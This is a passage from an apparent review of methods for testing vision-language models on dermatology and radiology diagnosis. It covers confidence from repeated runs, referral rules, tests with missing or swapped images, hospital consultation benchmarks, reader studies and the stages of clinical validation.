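The score is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when the runs are spread evenly over all the options. With five runs on a question with five options, a split of three to two scores 0.58, while three runs for one answer and one each for two others scores 0.41, although the leading answer gets 60% of the votes both times. When only two answers are possible, such as benign and malignant, the vote share determines the entropy, so both measures rank the cases in the same order and there is no benefit to computing the entropy.

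The team compared the signals using the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in the first run | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
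| Vote share | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Entropy score | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid of vote share and stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Agreement across runs was clearly a better signal than stated confidence only for Gemini, whose stated confidence on the first run was nearly useless. For Claude and GPT-5, the confidence stated in a single run did about as well as agreement across 20 runs, given intervals of roughly 0.1 on either side of each figure. Han and colleagues suspect that the first run did well by luck, because averaging stated confidence over more runs made it a less reliable signal for both models. For GPT-4o, neither signal did significantly better than guessing.

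The hybrid multiplies an answer's vote share by the average confidence the model stated for it. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80% and eight choose B with 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36, so the case gets a confidence of 48. The hybrid beat the plain vote share for all four models, but by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the team devised it after seeing these 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones. About ten runs were enough for each agreement measure to stabilize.

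The hybrid also had the lowest calibration error for three of the four models, at 0.10 for GPT-5, 0.19 for Claude and 0.36 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47 for the first stated confidence. Part of this improvement may come simply from multiplying the vote share by a confidence below 100%, which always gives a smaller number. For overconfident models, almost any smaller number will be closer to the actual accuracy. The entropy score has the same advantage when the vote share is high. For example, a split of 18 to two gives a vote share of 0.90 but an entropy score of 0.80.

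In a clinic, harmful errors matter more than other errors. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient. Confidence, measured by the entropy of repeated runs, averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on dangerous wrong ones. Dangerous errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and 8.0% of all answers were dangerous errors with at least 80% confidence. A rule that referred every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have let through two-thirds of the dangerous errors.

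These questions had no images, and many of the models were small. On the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a harmful answer, so the worst errors clustered on a few questions that misled most models. The same may well happen with skin disease. If some kinds of lesion, such as melanomas with little pigment, mislead most models, a clinic might do better to refer those kinds every time, regardless of the answers from repeated runs.

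### A referral rule on 100 cases

In this invented example, a clinic runs a model five times on each of 100 lesions. The clinic accepts the answer if all five runs agree and otherwise refers the lesion to a doctor.

| | Vote right | Vote wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs agree | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Runs disagree | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All lesions | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accepting every vote would produce 30 errors. The rule refers 40 lesions, including 20 of the 30 errors, which leaves ten errors among the 60 answers that the clinic accepts, or 17%. Referring 40 lesions at random would have caught only 12 errors. If the doctor is right about 90% of the referred lesions, that adds four mistakes, for a total of 14 in 100. The area under the curve for this example is 0.69, near the middle of the range in the ultrasound study, so agreement of about that quality can catch two-thirds of the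 errors if a doctor reviews 40% of the lesions.

The same rule does much worse on the 52 dermoscopic images that Güler and colleagues used, if the clinic accepts an answer when all three runs agree:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting errors without the rule | 19 of 52 (37%) | 22 of 52 (42%) | 22 of 52 (42%) |
| Images referred | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Errors among the referred images | 5 | 5 | 7 |
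| Errors that random referral would catch | 4.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Errors among the accepted answers | 14 of 40 (35%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |

For Claude, the rule was barely better than choosing 12 images at random. The areas under the curve are 0.53 for Claude and 0.56 for the other two models. Three runs give a coarser signal than 20, and a model that labels a melanoma benign 95% of the time will usually give that answer in all three runs.

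A clinic would also treat "benign" and "malignant" answers differently, which a count of errors ignores. It would examine any lesion labelled malignant in every run, so trusting unanimous answers could save work only when they were "benign". Gemini gave 43 unanimous "benign" answers, and 17 of those lesions were melanomas. Half the test set was melanomas, which makes the rule look worse than it would in practice. Among 1,000 suspicious spots, made up of 20 melanomas and 980 naevi like those in the test set, the rule would clear all the naevi and about 13 melanomas. A cleared spot would then have a 1.3% chance of being melanoma, compared with 2% without the model.

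A tester needs about 300 all-clears, all of them correct, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all-clears are wrong (the rule of three). The tester also has to choose the number of runs and the threshold beforehand, using other images.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on stated confidence in medical image questions, describes the reverse arrangement, in which the doctor sees every patient and the software shows the model's suggestion only when its confidence is high. The reasoning is that a doctor has to check every suggestion she sees, and a confident wrong one may sway her. This arrangement limits the harm from unreliable confidence ratings, because withholding a suggestion only loses a chance to help. It still requires ratings that vary from case to case, and those in the SCIN test hardly varied.

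Models that return a number for each option may give a better signal of which answers to trust. In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) modified a small open VLM to score a fixed list of answers in one pass without writing text, and trained it on medical questions. Its accuracy was 62% on the whole test and 93% on the 14% of questions where it was most confident. Accuracy on the rest was about 57%, so a clinic that accepted only those confident answers would refer about six cases in seven. Questions about figures from medical journals made up 92% of the test and dermoscopic images only 4%, so these results are weak evidence about performance on skin images. They do show that a trained score can pick out a group of mostly reliable answers, which stated confidence could not do in the SCIN test.

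### Why agreement can deceive

Repeated runs may agree because the image is clear, or because something other than the image determines the answer. When Güler and colleagues supplied a single misleading word with each image, nearly all the answers from all three models were wrong. The runs, which had disagreed on 15% to 25% of the unaltered images, now agreed almost perfectly, and average stated confidence was no lower than before. Any referral rule based on confidence or agreement would have accepted these answers. The team chose each word to contradict the true diagnosis, so this is a worst case rather than an estimate of how often such errors happen. Testers should still check for writing on or with the images before running anything, because a correct label would inflate the score just as easily.

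Text in the prompt can have a similar effect on a small model. In their study of MedGemma-4B, Wang and colleagues added a short description of each disease to the list of options. On PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin photographs, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 46% to 52%. When they shuffled the descriptions so that each was paired with the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 16%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, looked for answers that were steady for the wrong reason. They asked five versions of two medical VLMs yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the image showed fluid around the lung. They asked each question in several wordings, and once without the image, so they measured agreement between wordings rather than between repeated runs. An answer counted as steady if it was the same for every wording, and as independent of the image if it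 stayed the same without the image.

LLaVA-Rad, a model built for radiology, was the steadiest model and also the most worrying. Rewording the questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, changed its answer on only 1.5% of them. On the other 98.5%, its answer also stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. Its accuracy was 83%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 81%. Across the ten combinations of model and image set, those with fewer answers that changed with the wording tended to have more answers that were steady but independent of the image (correlation −0.89).

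Some of that correlation follows from how the measure is defined. MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 82% of the PadChest questions, so at most 18% could have been both steady and independent of the image. A fairer comparison counts every answer that stayed the same without the image, steady or not. The correlation calculated that way from the published shares is still −0.83, so the result doesn't depend on the definition, though it is based on only ten points from five related models.

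Training MedGemma to be consistent made this problem worse. On a balanced set of 98 questions, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 43% to 20% with light training and to 4% with heavier training. Meanwhile, the share of steady answers that didn't need the image rose from 26% to 58% and then 79%. A model can most easily give the same answer to every wording by ignoring whatever makes the cases differ. The steady answers that didn't need the image also had lower entropy than the ones that used the image but changed with the wording, so a filter that removed uncertain answers would have kept the wrong group.

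### Testing whether the answer rests on the picture

The simplest check is to run each case again without the image, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Suppose a model reads X-rays perfectly and answers "yes" whenever the image is missing. On PadChest, its answers with and without the image would match 81% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat the share of unchanged answers as an upper limit on how often a model relies on the text alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which studies the same behaviour inside the models, also calls the comparison a stand-in, because an answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the image.

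Models seldom point out that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that they never supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and for most of them the rate rose to between 90% and 100% with the extra instructions that testers commonly add. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a skin photograph that did not exist. It reported a disease more often than it gave an all-clear, and the diseases included melanoma. A patient whose upload fails without warning could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

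They then ran four models on six standard image tests with the images left out. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and the medical tests were the most vulnerable to this. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On questions with two options, a model that scores 65% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 77% of its accuracy. But luck can't explain how well a small text-only model did after they trained it on a large set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On questions held back for testing, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat the average radiologist by more than ten points, because many of the answers could be inferred from the wording of the questions.

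Testing a model without the images matters most when the text differs from case to case. GPT-4V named eight of nine skin diseases from written descriptions alone, so a test with full case histories needs a run without pictures to show what the pictures add. Lynch's prompt was the same for all 200 lesions. Without the images, a model could have averaged at most 25%, by always answering "naevus", so most of GPT-6 Astra's 42% must have come from looking at them. In the test of 26 melanomas and 26 naevi, a model without the images would average 50%, so the pictures added only 8 to 12 percentage points.

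With a fixed prompt, the missing-image test is still useful because it can show which diagnosis a model gives by default. A tester can send the prompt 50 times without a picture and count the diagnoses. If GPT-6 Astra mostly answered "basal cell carcinoma", that would suggest that it overused the diagnosis in Lynch's test because it defaults to it when the picture is unclear. A wide spread of answers would suggest that something in the pictures of the lesions led to the overuse. The tester should not mention that the image is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that there was no image and that they should guess. Mentioning it would therefore understate how much a model can get from the text.

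A tester can replace the image with another patient's while keeping the question and the patient's history, which avoids asking the model about a missing image. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this five times per question. Of the steady answers that had stayed the same when the image was removed, 78% to 97%, depending on the model, also stayed the same after the swap, compared with 26% to 77% of the steady answers that had depended on the image. Random swaps leave many answers unchanged for good reason, since the new X-ray may show the same thing. For skin images, a tester can choose a replacement that must change the right answer, such as a clear melanoma attached to the history of a patient with a naevus. If the model's answer still doesn't change, it is based on the history.

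Rewording the question tests whether the answer depends on details of the question that shouldn't matter. "Is this lesion cancerous?" and "Does this picture show a malignancy?" should get the same answer, and "Is this lesion harmless?" should get the opposite one. The reversed question is the most useful, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will contradict itself. The chest X-ray results show why passing this test means little unless the model has also passed one of the image tests.

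Most of the models in these experiments are small or about a year old. The leading models of late 2026 may notice a missing picture more often, so the percentages may not apply to them. However, Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes described missing images more often than older versions did. Including ten questions without a picture in any new test would show whether the model being tested notices that the picture is missing.

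### Describing before deciding

Hiding only the lesion is a harder test than removing the image, because the model still receives a picture of skin and has to detect that the lesion is missing. In the test by Wang and colleagues, MedGemma-4B diagnosed the hidden lesion in 88% of 200 images, and telling it to describe the visible features before giving a diagnosis cut this to 28%. Anyone repeating this test should also count refusals on the intact images, since a prompt that made the model decline everything would get a perfect score on the masked ones.

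The same prompt made MedGemma-4B more accurate on ordinary pictures:

| Image set | Direct answer | Description first |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinic photographs | 16.5% | 31.0% |
| eSkinHealth, tropical skin diseases in West Africa | 13.4% | 29.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, part of the set | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| SD-260, part of the set | 24.3% | 33.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 46.2% | 62.3% |

These gains are large for a change of wording, but they start from a low base, and the prompt helped some models less. Among three other small VLMs, biomed-Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 20.9% to 38.5% on Derm7pt, while InternVL3-4B rose only from 5.7% to 6.2%. The leading commercial models usually reason at length before they answer, so they may already get much of this benefit.

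Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes. On Fitzpatrick17k, the image's share of that weight rose from 2.9% to 4.0% when the model described the lesion first. But they averaged this share over the whole answer, including the description, and a model presumably attends more to an image while describing it. The rise therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis itself drew more on the image, and the team says proof would need further experiments.

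A description also gives the user something to check. MedGemma-4B misdiagnosed a patch of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma, citing a "pearly or waxy" surface that wasn't there. Anyone looking at the patient could have seen that the description was wrong without knowing the diagnosis. The check works only if the user compares the description with the lesion itself. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing images read just like descriptions of real ones, and when MedGemma-4B was prompted to grade its own descriptions against the pictures, it mostly rated them four or five out of five.

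## Testing on cases from real clinics

Most published tests use pictures selected for an archive, an atlas or a quiz. A hospital dermatologist has to work with whatever photographs a colleague took and a short consultation note. Jiang and colleagues gathered 5,811 such consultations, with 46,405 photographs, from the inpatient dermatology service at Yale New Haven Health, and tested GPT-4.1 and four open VLMs on samples of about 2,000 cases. GPT-4.1's top-3 accuracy was 32% to 49% on three public collections. On the hospital cases, it was 24.65% with the photographs alone and 38.93% when the referring doctor's note was added.

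### Why accuracy fell

| Model | Three public sets | Hospital photographs | Photographs and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4–48.6% | 24.7% | 38.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 20.0–39.5% | 13.4% | 28.8% |
| InternVL | 4.2–20.3% | 8.3% | 21.5% |
| LLaVA-Med | 5.5–8.1% | 4.1% | 27.5% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.6–11.1% | 1.5% | 6.1% |

The hospital cases differed from the public sets in several ways at once. The photographs had uneven lighting and framing, and often showed several lesions or a cluttered background. They had never been online, so no model could have memorised them. The patients were also sicker, with many drug reactions and other severe diseases.

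Severe diseases made up 44% of the hospital cases but only about 19% of each public set. We can estimate how much this matters, because GPT-4.1's accuracy from photographs was 19.5% on severe cases and 28.6% on the others. If only 19% of the hospital cases had been severe, its accuracy would have been

0.19 × 19.5% + 0.81 × 28.6% = 26.9%

The higher share of severe cases therefore explains only about two points of the drop. Severity is a coarse way to divide cases, though, and the milder hospital cases may also have been harder than the milder atlas cases. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied the same kind of problem in a model that moved from telemedicine to a new setting. If there are enough cases of each disease, a tester can refine the calculation above by grouping cases by disease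 instead of severity.

Another difference was that the reference was the diagnosis, or list of diagnoses, that the dermatologist recorded at the end of the consultation, presumably after examining the patient and reading the note. No dermatologist diagnosed the same cases from the photographs alone. GPT-4.1's score of 24.65% therefore reflects both information missing from the photographs and what the model missed in them, and we can't separate the two without a human score.

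Another language model acted as judge and marked the answers. Three dermatologists checked a sample from the open models. They agreed with 94% of the hospital answers that the judge had marked right, but the judge had marked only 81% of the answers they considered right as correct. Correcting for both errors multiplies a score by 0.94/0.81, which would raise GPT-4.1 from 25% to 29%. The correction for the public sets is almost the same, so strict marking doesn't explain the drop. But the check covered only a few dozen right answers, and none from GPT-4.1.

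The drop in accuracy on hospital cases may be larger than reported, because Jiang and colleagues left missing answers out of the scores. Judging by the width of their confidence intervals, GPT-4.1 gave a usable answer in only about 1,670 of the 2,000 hospital cases, compared with all 2,000 in each public set. If the missing answers counted as wrong, its accuracy on the hospital cases would be about 20.5% from photographs and 32% with notes.

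The dermatologists also rated how well the open models described the images. MedGemma-4B's descriptions of hospital cases averaged just over 4 out of 5 for relevant visual detail when its diagnosis was right, and just over 1 when it was wrong. Ratings for the accuracy of its medical statements differed less, averaging about 4.5 for right diagnoses and 3.4 to 3.8 for wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at extracting visual features rather than at reasoning. That is plausible, but raters who can see that a diagnosis is right may also rate its description more generously. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested MedGemma-4B's image encoder on its own, it outperformed the full model, which suggests that the encoder captures some visual information that is later lost.

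GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and none of the open models has more than 13 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 may do much better on these consultations, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much. All the photographs came from inpatients, so the results do not cover patients at home or in general practice. The dermatology team took some of the photographs, so they may be better than the pictures a general practitioner would send.

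### What the referring doctor's note adds

Some notes only described the patient, while others suggested a diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues labelled a note "leading" if it proposed a skin disease that might explain the problem. Mentioning a skin disease the patient had in the past didn't count.

They reported two rates for each model: *d*, the share of right answers that became wrong when they added the note, and *e*, the share of wrong answers that became right. If *a* is the accuracy from photographs alone, the accuracy with notes is

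*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

For GPT-4.1 and descriptive notes, *a* was 23.5%, *d* was 32.8% and *e* was 21.5%, which gives 32%. These are the results per 100 cases for GPT-4.1 and for the open model that gained most from notes:

| Per 100 cases | GPT-4.1, descriptive note | GPT-4.1, leading note | LLaVA-Med, descriptive note | LLaVA-Med, leading note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from photographs | 24 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
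| Right answers lost | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 | 29 | 17 | 36 |
| Right with the note | 32 | 47 | 19 | 37 |

Both kinds of note helped overall, and leading notes helped far more. The two groups of cases were about equally hard to diagnose from photographs, so the larger gain probably came from the suggested diagnosis. LLaVA-Med got 4 cases in 100 right from photographs and 37 with a leading note, so most of its right answers with the note must have depended on the text.

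The models deserve less credit for this if the referring doctors were often right. If the doctors' suggestions were correct in 45% of cases, a program that copied them would do about as well as GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the suggestions were correct, and they don't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. The dermatologist who supplied the reference diagnosis had presumably read the same note, so a mistaken suggestion could have influenced both her and the model.

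Notes also led models to get some cases wrong that they had got right from photographs. GPT-4.1 lost a third of its right answers with a descriptive note and nearly a quarter with a leading one. The rate of these losses, *d*, is a share of the cases a model had got right from photographs, although the paper describes it as the proportion of cases in which notes made performance worse. The highest rate, 84% for SkinGPT-4, appears to be 16 cases out of 19, because that model had got so few of the roughly 1,000 cases right from photographs.

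Some right answers might have been lost even if no note had been added, because a model can change its answer when it sees the same picture again. A second run on the photographs alone would show how many. To learn how a model uses a doctor's suggestion, a tester could also run the note without the photographs, the note with the suggestion deleted, and the note with a plausible wrong suggestion in its place. The last test matters most for safety, because in the melanoma test by Güler, Kraus and colleagues, one misleading word made nearly every answer wrong.

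Who writes the note can matter too. GPT-4.1 scored 39% with the referring doctor's original question and 43% with a shortened version, while LLaVA-Med rose from 27% to 33%. A dermatologist wrote the short version while logging the case, and may have kept the details that pointed to the diagnosis. The two sets of cases weren't identical, so this is only a possible explanation, but testers should be wary of histories edited by someone who already knew the diagnosis.

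### Finding the urgent cases

A model that can't name a disease might still identify patients who need to be seen quickly, which Jiang and colleagues consider a more realistic use in the near term. The judge checked each model's diagnoses against a list of severe diseases to determine whether the model had in effect flagged the case as urgent.

| Model | Photographs: sensitivity | Photographs: specificity | With note: sensitivity | With note: specificity |
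|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 73% | 59% | 60% |
| MedGemma-4B | 46% | 61% | 61% | 52% |
| LLaVA-Med | 23% | 75% | 65% | 49% |

Notes raised the sensitivity of all three models but lowered their specificity. If a program flagged cases at random, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%, however many it flagged. LLaVA-Med's total rose from 98% with photographs alone to 114% with notes, and GPT-4.1's rose from 110% to 119%. So the notes added information, but much of the rise in sensitivity came from the models naming severe diseases more often.

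In 1,000 consultations like these, GPT-4.1 with notes would flag 487 patients, of whom 260 (53%) would have a severe disease, compared with 44% of all patients. Among the 513 it didn't flag, 180, or about one in three, would also have a severe disease, so no hospital could safely make the unflagged patients wait.

Even this performance was partly due to notes that suggested a diagnosis. When the models were given notes that didn't, sensitivity was 56% for GPT-4.1, 55% for MedGemma-4B and 52% for LLaVA-Med. On the public photographs, where it had no notes, GPT-4.1 caught only 16% to 21% of severe cases. It did worst on SCIN, the collection most like the photographs patients send.

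These figures may underestimate how well a model could judge urgency if asked directly. A model might name a mild rash first and still advise an urgent appointment because it couldn't rule out something worse.

### Rare and awkward lesions

Hospital consultations are mostly about rashes and reactions. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for growths. Luc Thomas, a senior member of the team, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons of doctors and software seemed unfair to the doctors, because many mainly involved telling melanomas from naevi. His team used an existing training test with 1,117 cases, including many other growths and some very rare cancers.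 Each case has a patient history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image.

The team compared 652 physicians with an early CNN and two versions of PanDerm, an image model that learned from about two million unlabelled skin images. PanDerm is not a chat assistant, and no version of GPT, Claude or Gemini took part. Everyone chose from nine diagnostic categories. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives these results:

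| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Early CNN | 56.7% |

PanDerm had done better against doctors in earlier tests. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), which introduced PanDerm, reported that the model outperformed clinicians at detecting early melanoma. On the wider range of lesions, it did about as well as doctors with three to ten years' experience.

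The two-point gap between PanDerm and the experts is less certain than it looks. According to Thomas, each system was tested about 100,000 times, but the tests presumably all drew on the same 1,117 cases, so repeating them added no new cases. If we count each case once, the interval for PanDerm's accuracy runs from about 69% to 75%, which includes the experts' score. The comparison is fairer because the experts faced the same pool of cases, but a different set of 1,117 lesions could plausibly erase the gap.

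The image-only PanDerm was much better than the physicians at identifying benign lesions. When lesions were classified only as benign or malignant, its specificity was 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten cancers.

Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians had higher sensitivity than PanDerm, and that the most experienced physicians had the highest. The published averages don't quite fit the first claim. The physicians' specificity was 65% and their balanced accuracy was 0.65, which implies a sensitivity of 65%, slightly below PanDerm's. The advantage in finding cancers may therefore be limited mainly to the most experienced physicians.

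A clinic could probably catch many of the cancers PanDerm missed by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms, since its area under the curve was 0.91. But a lower threshold may not help with every kind of lesion. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the team's observation that many of the missed cancers seemed to be on the hands and feet, possibly because public training images include few melanomas from those sites. The patients were also largely of European origin, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy on dark skin.

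Differences between the tests may explain why the early CNN came last while Lynch's small CNN beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch compared his network with general-purpose VLMs, while Anriot and colleagues compared theirs with doctors and a much larger model built for skin. Lynch's network had also been trained on images from the archive that supplied his test lesions, all of which had one of the six diagnoses covered by its training. The early CNN was tested on images from another source, including kinds of tumour that may have been absent from its training data. Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues had already criticised earlier comparisons for not testing these two difficulties properly, in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*.

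Yan and colleagues probably gave a VLM the same test. They ran DermFM-Zero, which matches images to text, on 1,117 cases from the same platform and reported an accuracy of 71.7%, almost the same as PanDerm's. Dermatologists averaged 69.4% and general practitioners 59.6%. They state in the abstract that the model significantly outperformed board-certified dermatologists, but it scored lower than doctors with three to ten years' experience (73.2%) and those with more than ten years (73.7%). The average for all readers was lower because 454 of the 1,090 results came from people with less than a year's experience.

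Yan and colleagues describe those 1,090 as clinicians. Anriot and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report 1,092 tests by 652 physicians, so the 1,090 are more likely tests than people. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence about how doctors compare with software.

### When a doctor uses the model

All the results above come from models tested alone. A clinic that buys a model will usually have its doctors use it, and the separate scores of doctors and model don't determine how well doctors diagnose with the model's help.

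A model can help a doctor catch more cancers or cause her to miss more, depending on which of its advice she follows. Suppose a doctor sees 100 cancers and recognises 80. A model recognises 70, made up of 55 that she recognised and 15 that she missed. If she acts on every warning from the model and ignores its all-clears, she will catch 95 but also raise more false alarms. If she instead defers to the model in one in five disagreements, in either direction, she will gain 3 cancers and lose 5, and end up with 78.

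DermFM-Zero's developers tested this in two reader studies, in which a total of 64 people used the model. They report over 1,100 clinicians across all their reader studies, but nearly all of these took part in the comparison above, in which nobody used the model.

In the first study, 30 general practitioners diagnosed cases from a bank of 150 photographs covering 98 skin conditions. They wrote down their diagnoses and a plan for each patient, then saw the model's three most likely diagnoses and could revise their diagnoses and plan. In the second, 34 clinicians did the same with dermoscopic images and close-ups from MILK10k, choosing among 11 kinds of lesion and four actions, from dismissing the lesion to cutting it out.

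| | Alone | With DermFM-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners: right diagnosis in the first three | 26% | 48% |
| General practitioners: adequate plan | 50% | 59% |
| General practitioners: potentially harmful plan | 40% | 34% |
| Suspected skin cancer: right diagnosis | 50% | 61% |
| Suspected skin cancer: appropriate action | 70% | 73% |

Assistance from the model improved doctors' diagnoses much more than their decisions about what to do. In the second study, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 12 points, but the rate of appropriate actions rose by fewer than three. Many of the corrected diagnoses must have required the same action as the original ones, or failed to change the doctor's mind about what to do. If the study had measured only diagnoses, the model would have seemed several times more useful to patients than it did when judged by doctors' decisions.

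The evidence on harm is weak. The *p*-value of 0.048 for the drop in potentially harmful plans comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that the model can only help. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. The detailed results list 12 readers, but the main text gives 30, so the sample may have been smaller than it seems. In the second study, recognition of melanoma rose from 69% to 75%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23).

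Less experienced readers gained the most. The 18 non-experts in the second study went from 45% to 59% with the model, while the 16 experts scored 55% without it. The intervals overlap widely (54–64% and 48–62%), so it is safer to say that the model brought the non-experts to about the level of unassisted experts than to say, as Yan and colleagues do, that they surpassed them. The assisted non-experts still trailed the unassisted experts in their decisions, 70% to 74%.

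Part of the improvement may come from a second look. Every reader saw each case first without the model and then immediately with it, so some might have corrected themselves anyway. *Development and assessment of an artificial intelligence-based tool for skin condition diagnosis*, an earlier study with primary care physicians and nurse practitioners, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each clinician to see a given case either with or without the software. Participants switched between the two conditions in batches of 50 cases.

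One advantage of the before-and-after design is that it records exactly which answers changed. Yan and colleagues could have counted how often wrong advice led a reader to abandon a right answer, but they published only the totals, which show that good advice outweighed bad on these cases. A rise from 50 right answers in 100 to 61 could mean that the model led readers to correct 11 wrong answers and abandon no right ones, or that it led them to correct 20 and abandon nine. The second would be much more worrying, particularly if the nine were melanomas. The general practitioners also became more confident in their diagnoses and plans with the model's help, but the results don't show whether their confidence rose less when the advice was wrong.

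A tester can use two numbers to measure how well a doctor judges when to follow the model. The first is how often she switches to the right answer when she was initially wrong and the model was right. The second is how often she switches to a wrong answer when she was initially right and the model was wrong. With 200 cases per doctor and a model that errs on 40% of them, a doctor who is right half the time might initially be right on only about 30 of the model's 80 errors, since the two tend to fail on the same lesions. Testers could estimate the second number better by adding cases in which the software deliberately shows a wrong diagnosis, provided the doctors learn the truth afterwards and no real patient depends on the answer.

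## What clinical validation would require

The VLM studies described so far used stored cases, so the models' answers never affected a patient's care. To find out whether a tool helps patients, a team needs a sequence of studies, each closer to ordinary practice than the last:

| Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Who uses the tool, on which lesions, and for which decision |
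| Frozen system | Which model version, prompt, number of runs and voting rules it tested |
| External test | Accuracy on images from clinics that played no part in development |
| Silent running | That the tool copes with every eligible patient in turn, while nobody acts on its answers |
| Prospective study | Accuracy against biopsy, or against follow-up for lesions judged benign |
| Trial | That patients do better with the tool than without it |
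| Monitoring | That performance holds up after release |

### A stated use and user

In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a hand-held device, for a narrow use. The device shines light into a lesion, measures the light that scatters back, and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". According to Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, a copy of the FDA's review, it is meant to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over with a lesion that already looks suspicious. It is not for screening, or for lesions on the palms, soles or ears or under the nails, where the company had not tested it.

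A chat assistant accepts any photograph from anybody, so a team that wants to validate one has to specify who will use it, on which patients and for what decision. "Helps a general practitioner decide whether to refer an adult's pigmented spot" is specific enough to test, unlike "helps with skin problems", because it determines which patients to enrol, which errors matter and whose unaided performance the tool has to beat.

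*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to an older checklist for diagnostic studies, after a process that involved more than 240 people. Items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include the intended use, the user's expertise, the software version, and whether the team set its cut-offs in advance. They also include whether the test cases have the same mix of disease as the intended patients, which most image sets in this field do not. DECIDE-AI covers early studies in live care, CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and CLEAR Derm covers AI that reads skin images. A team can satisfy a checklist and still have weak evidence, for example if it tested 30 textbook pictures and reported this accurately.

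### Why an update makes a new system

Clinical validation of a VLM tests the model together with the prompt, the size at which the software sends the image, the number of runs, and the rules for handling synonyms and ties. Changing any of these can change which patients are referred.

Suppose a model flags every melanoma in 60% of runs and every harmless lesion in 20%. These are the average results for 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, under four voting rules:

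| Rule for referral | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 12 | 196 |
| Majority of three runs | 13 | 102 |
| Majority of five runs | 14 | 57 |
| Any of three runs | 19 | 478 |

Real lesions differ, so the effects would be less regular in practice. But in this example, a clinic that validated the "any of three" rule and later switched to a majority of three to reduce appointments would miss seven melanomas instead of one, even with the same model and prompt.

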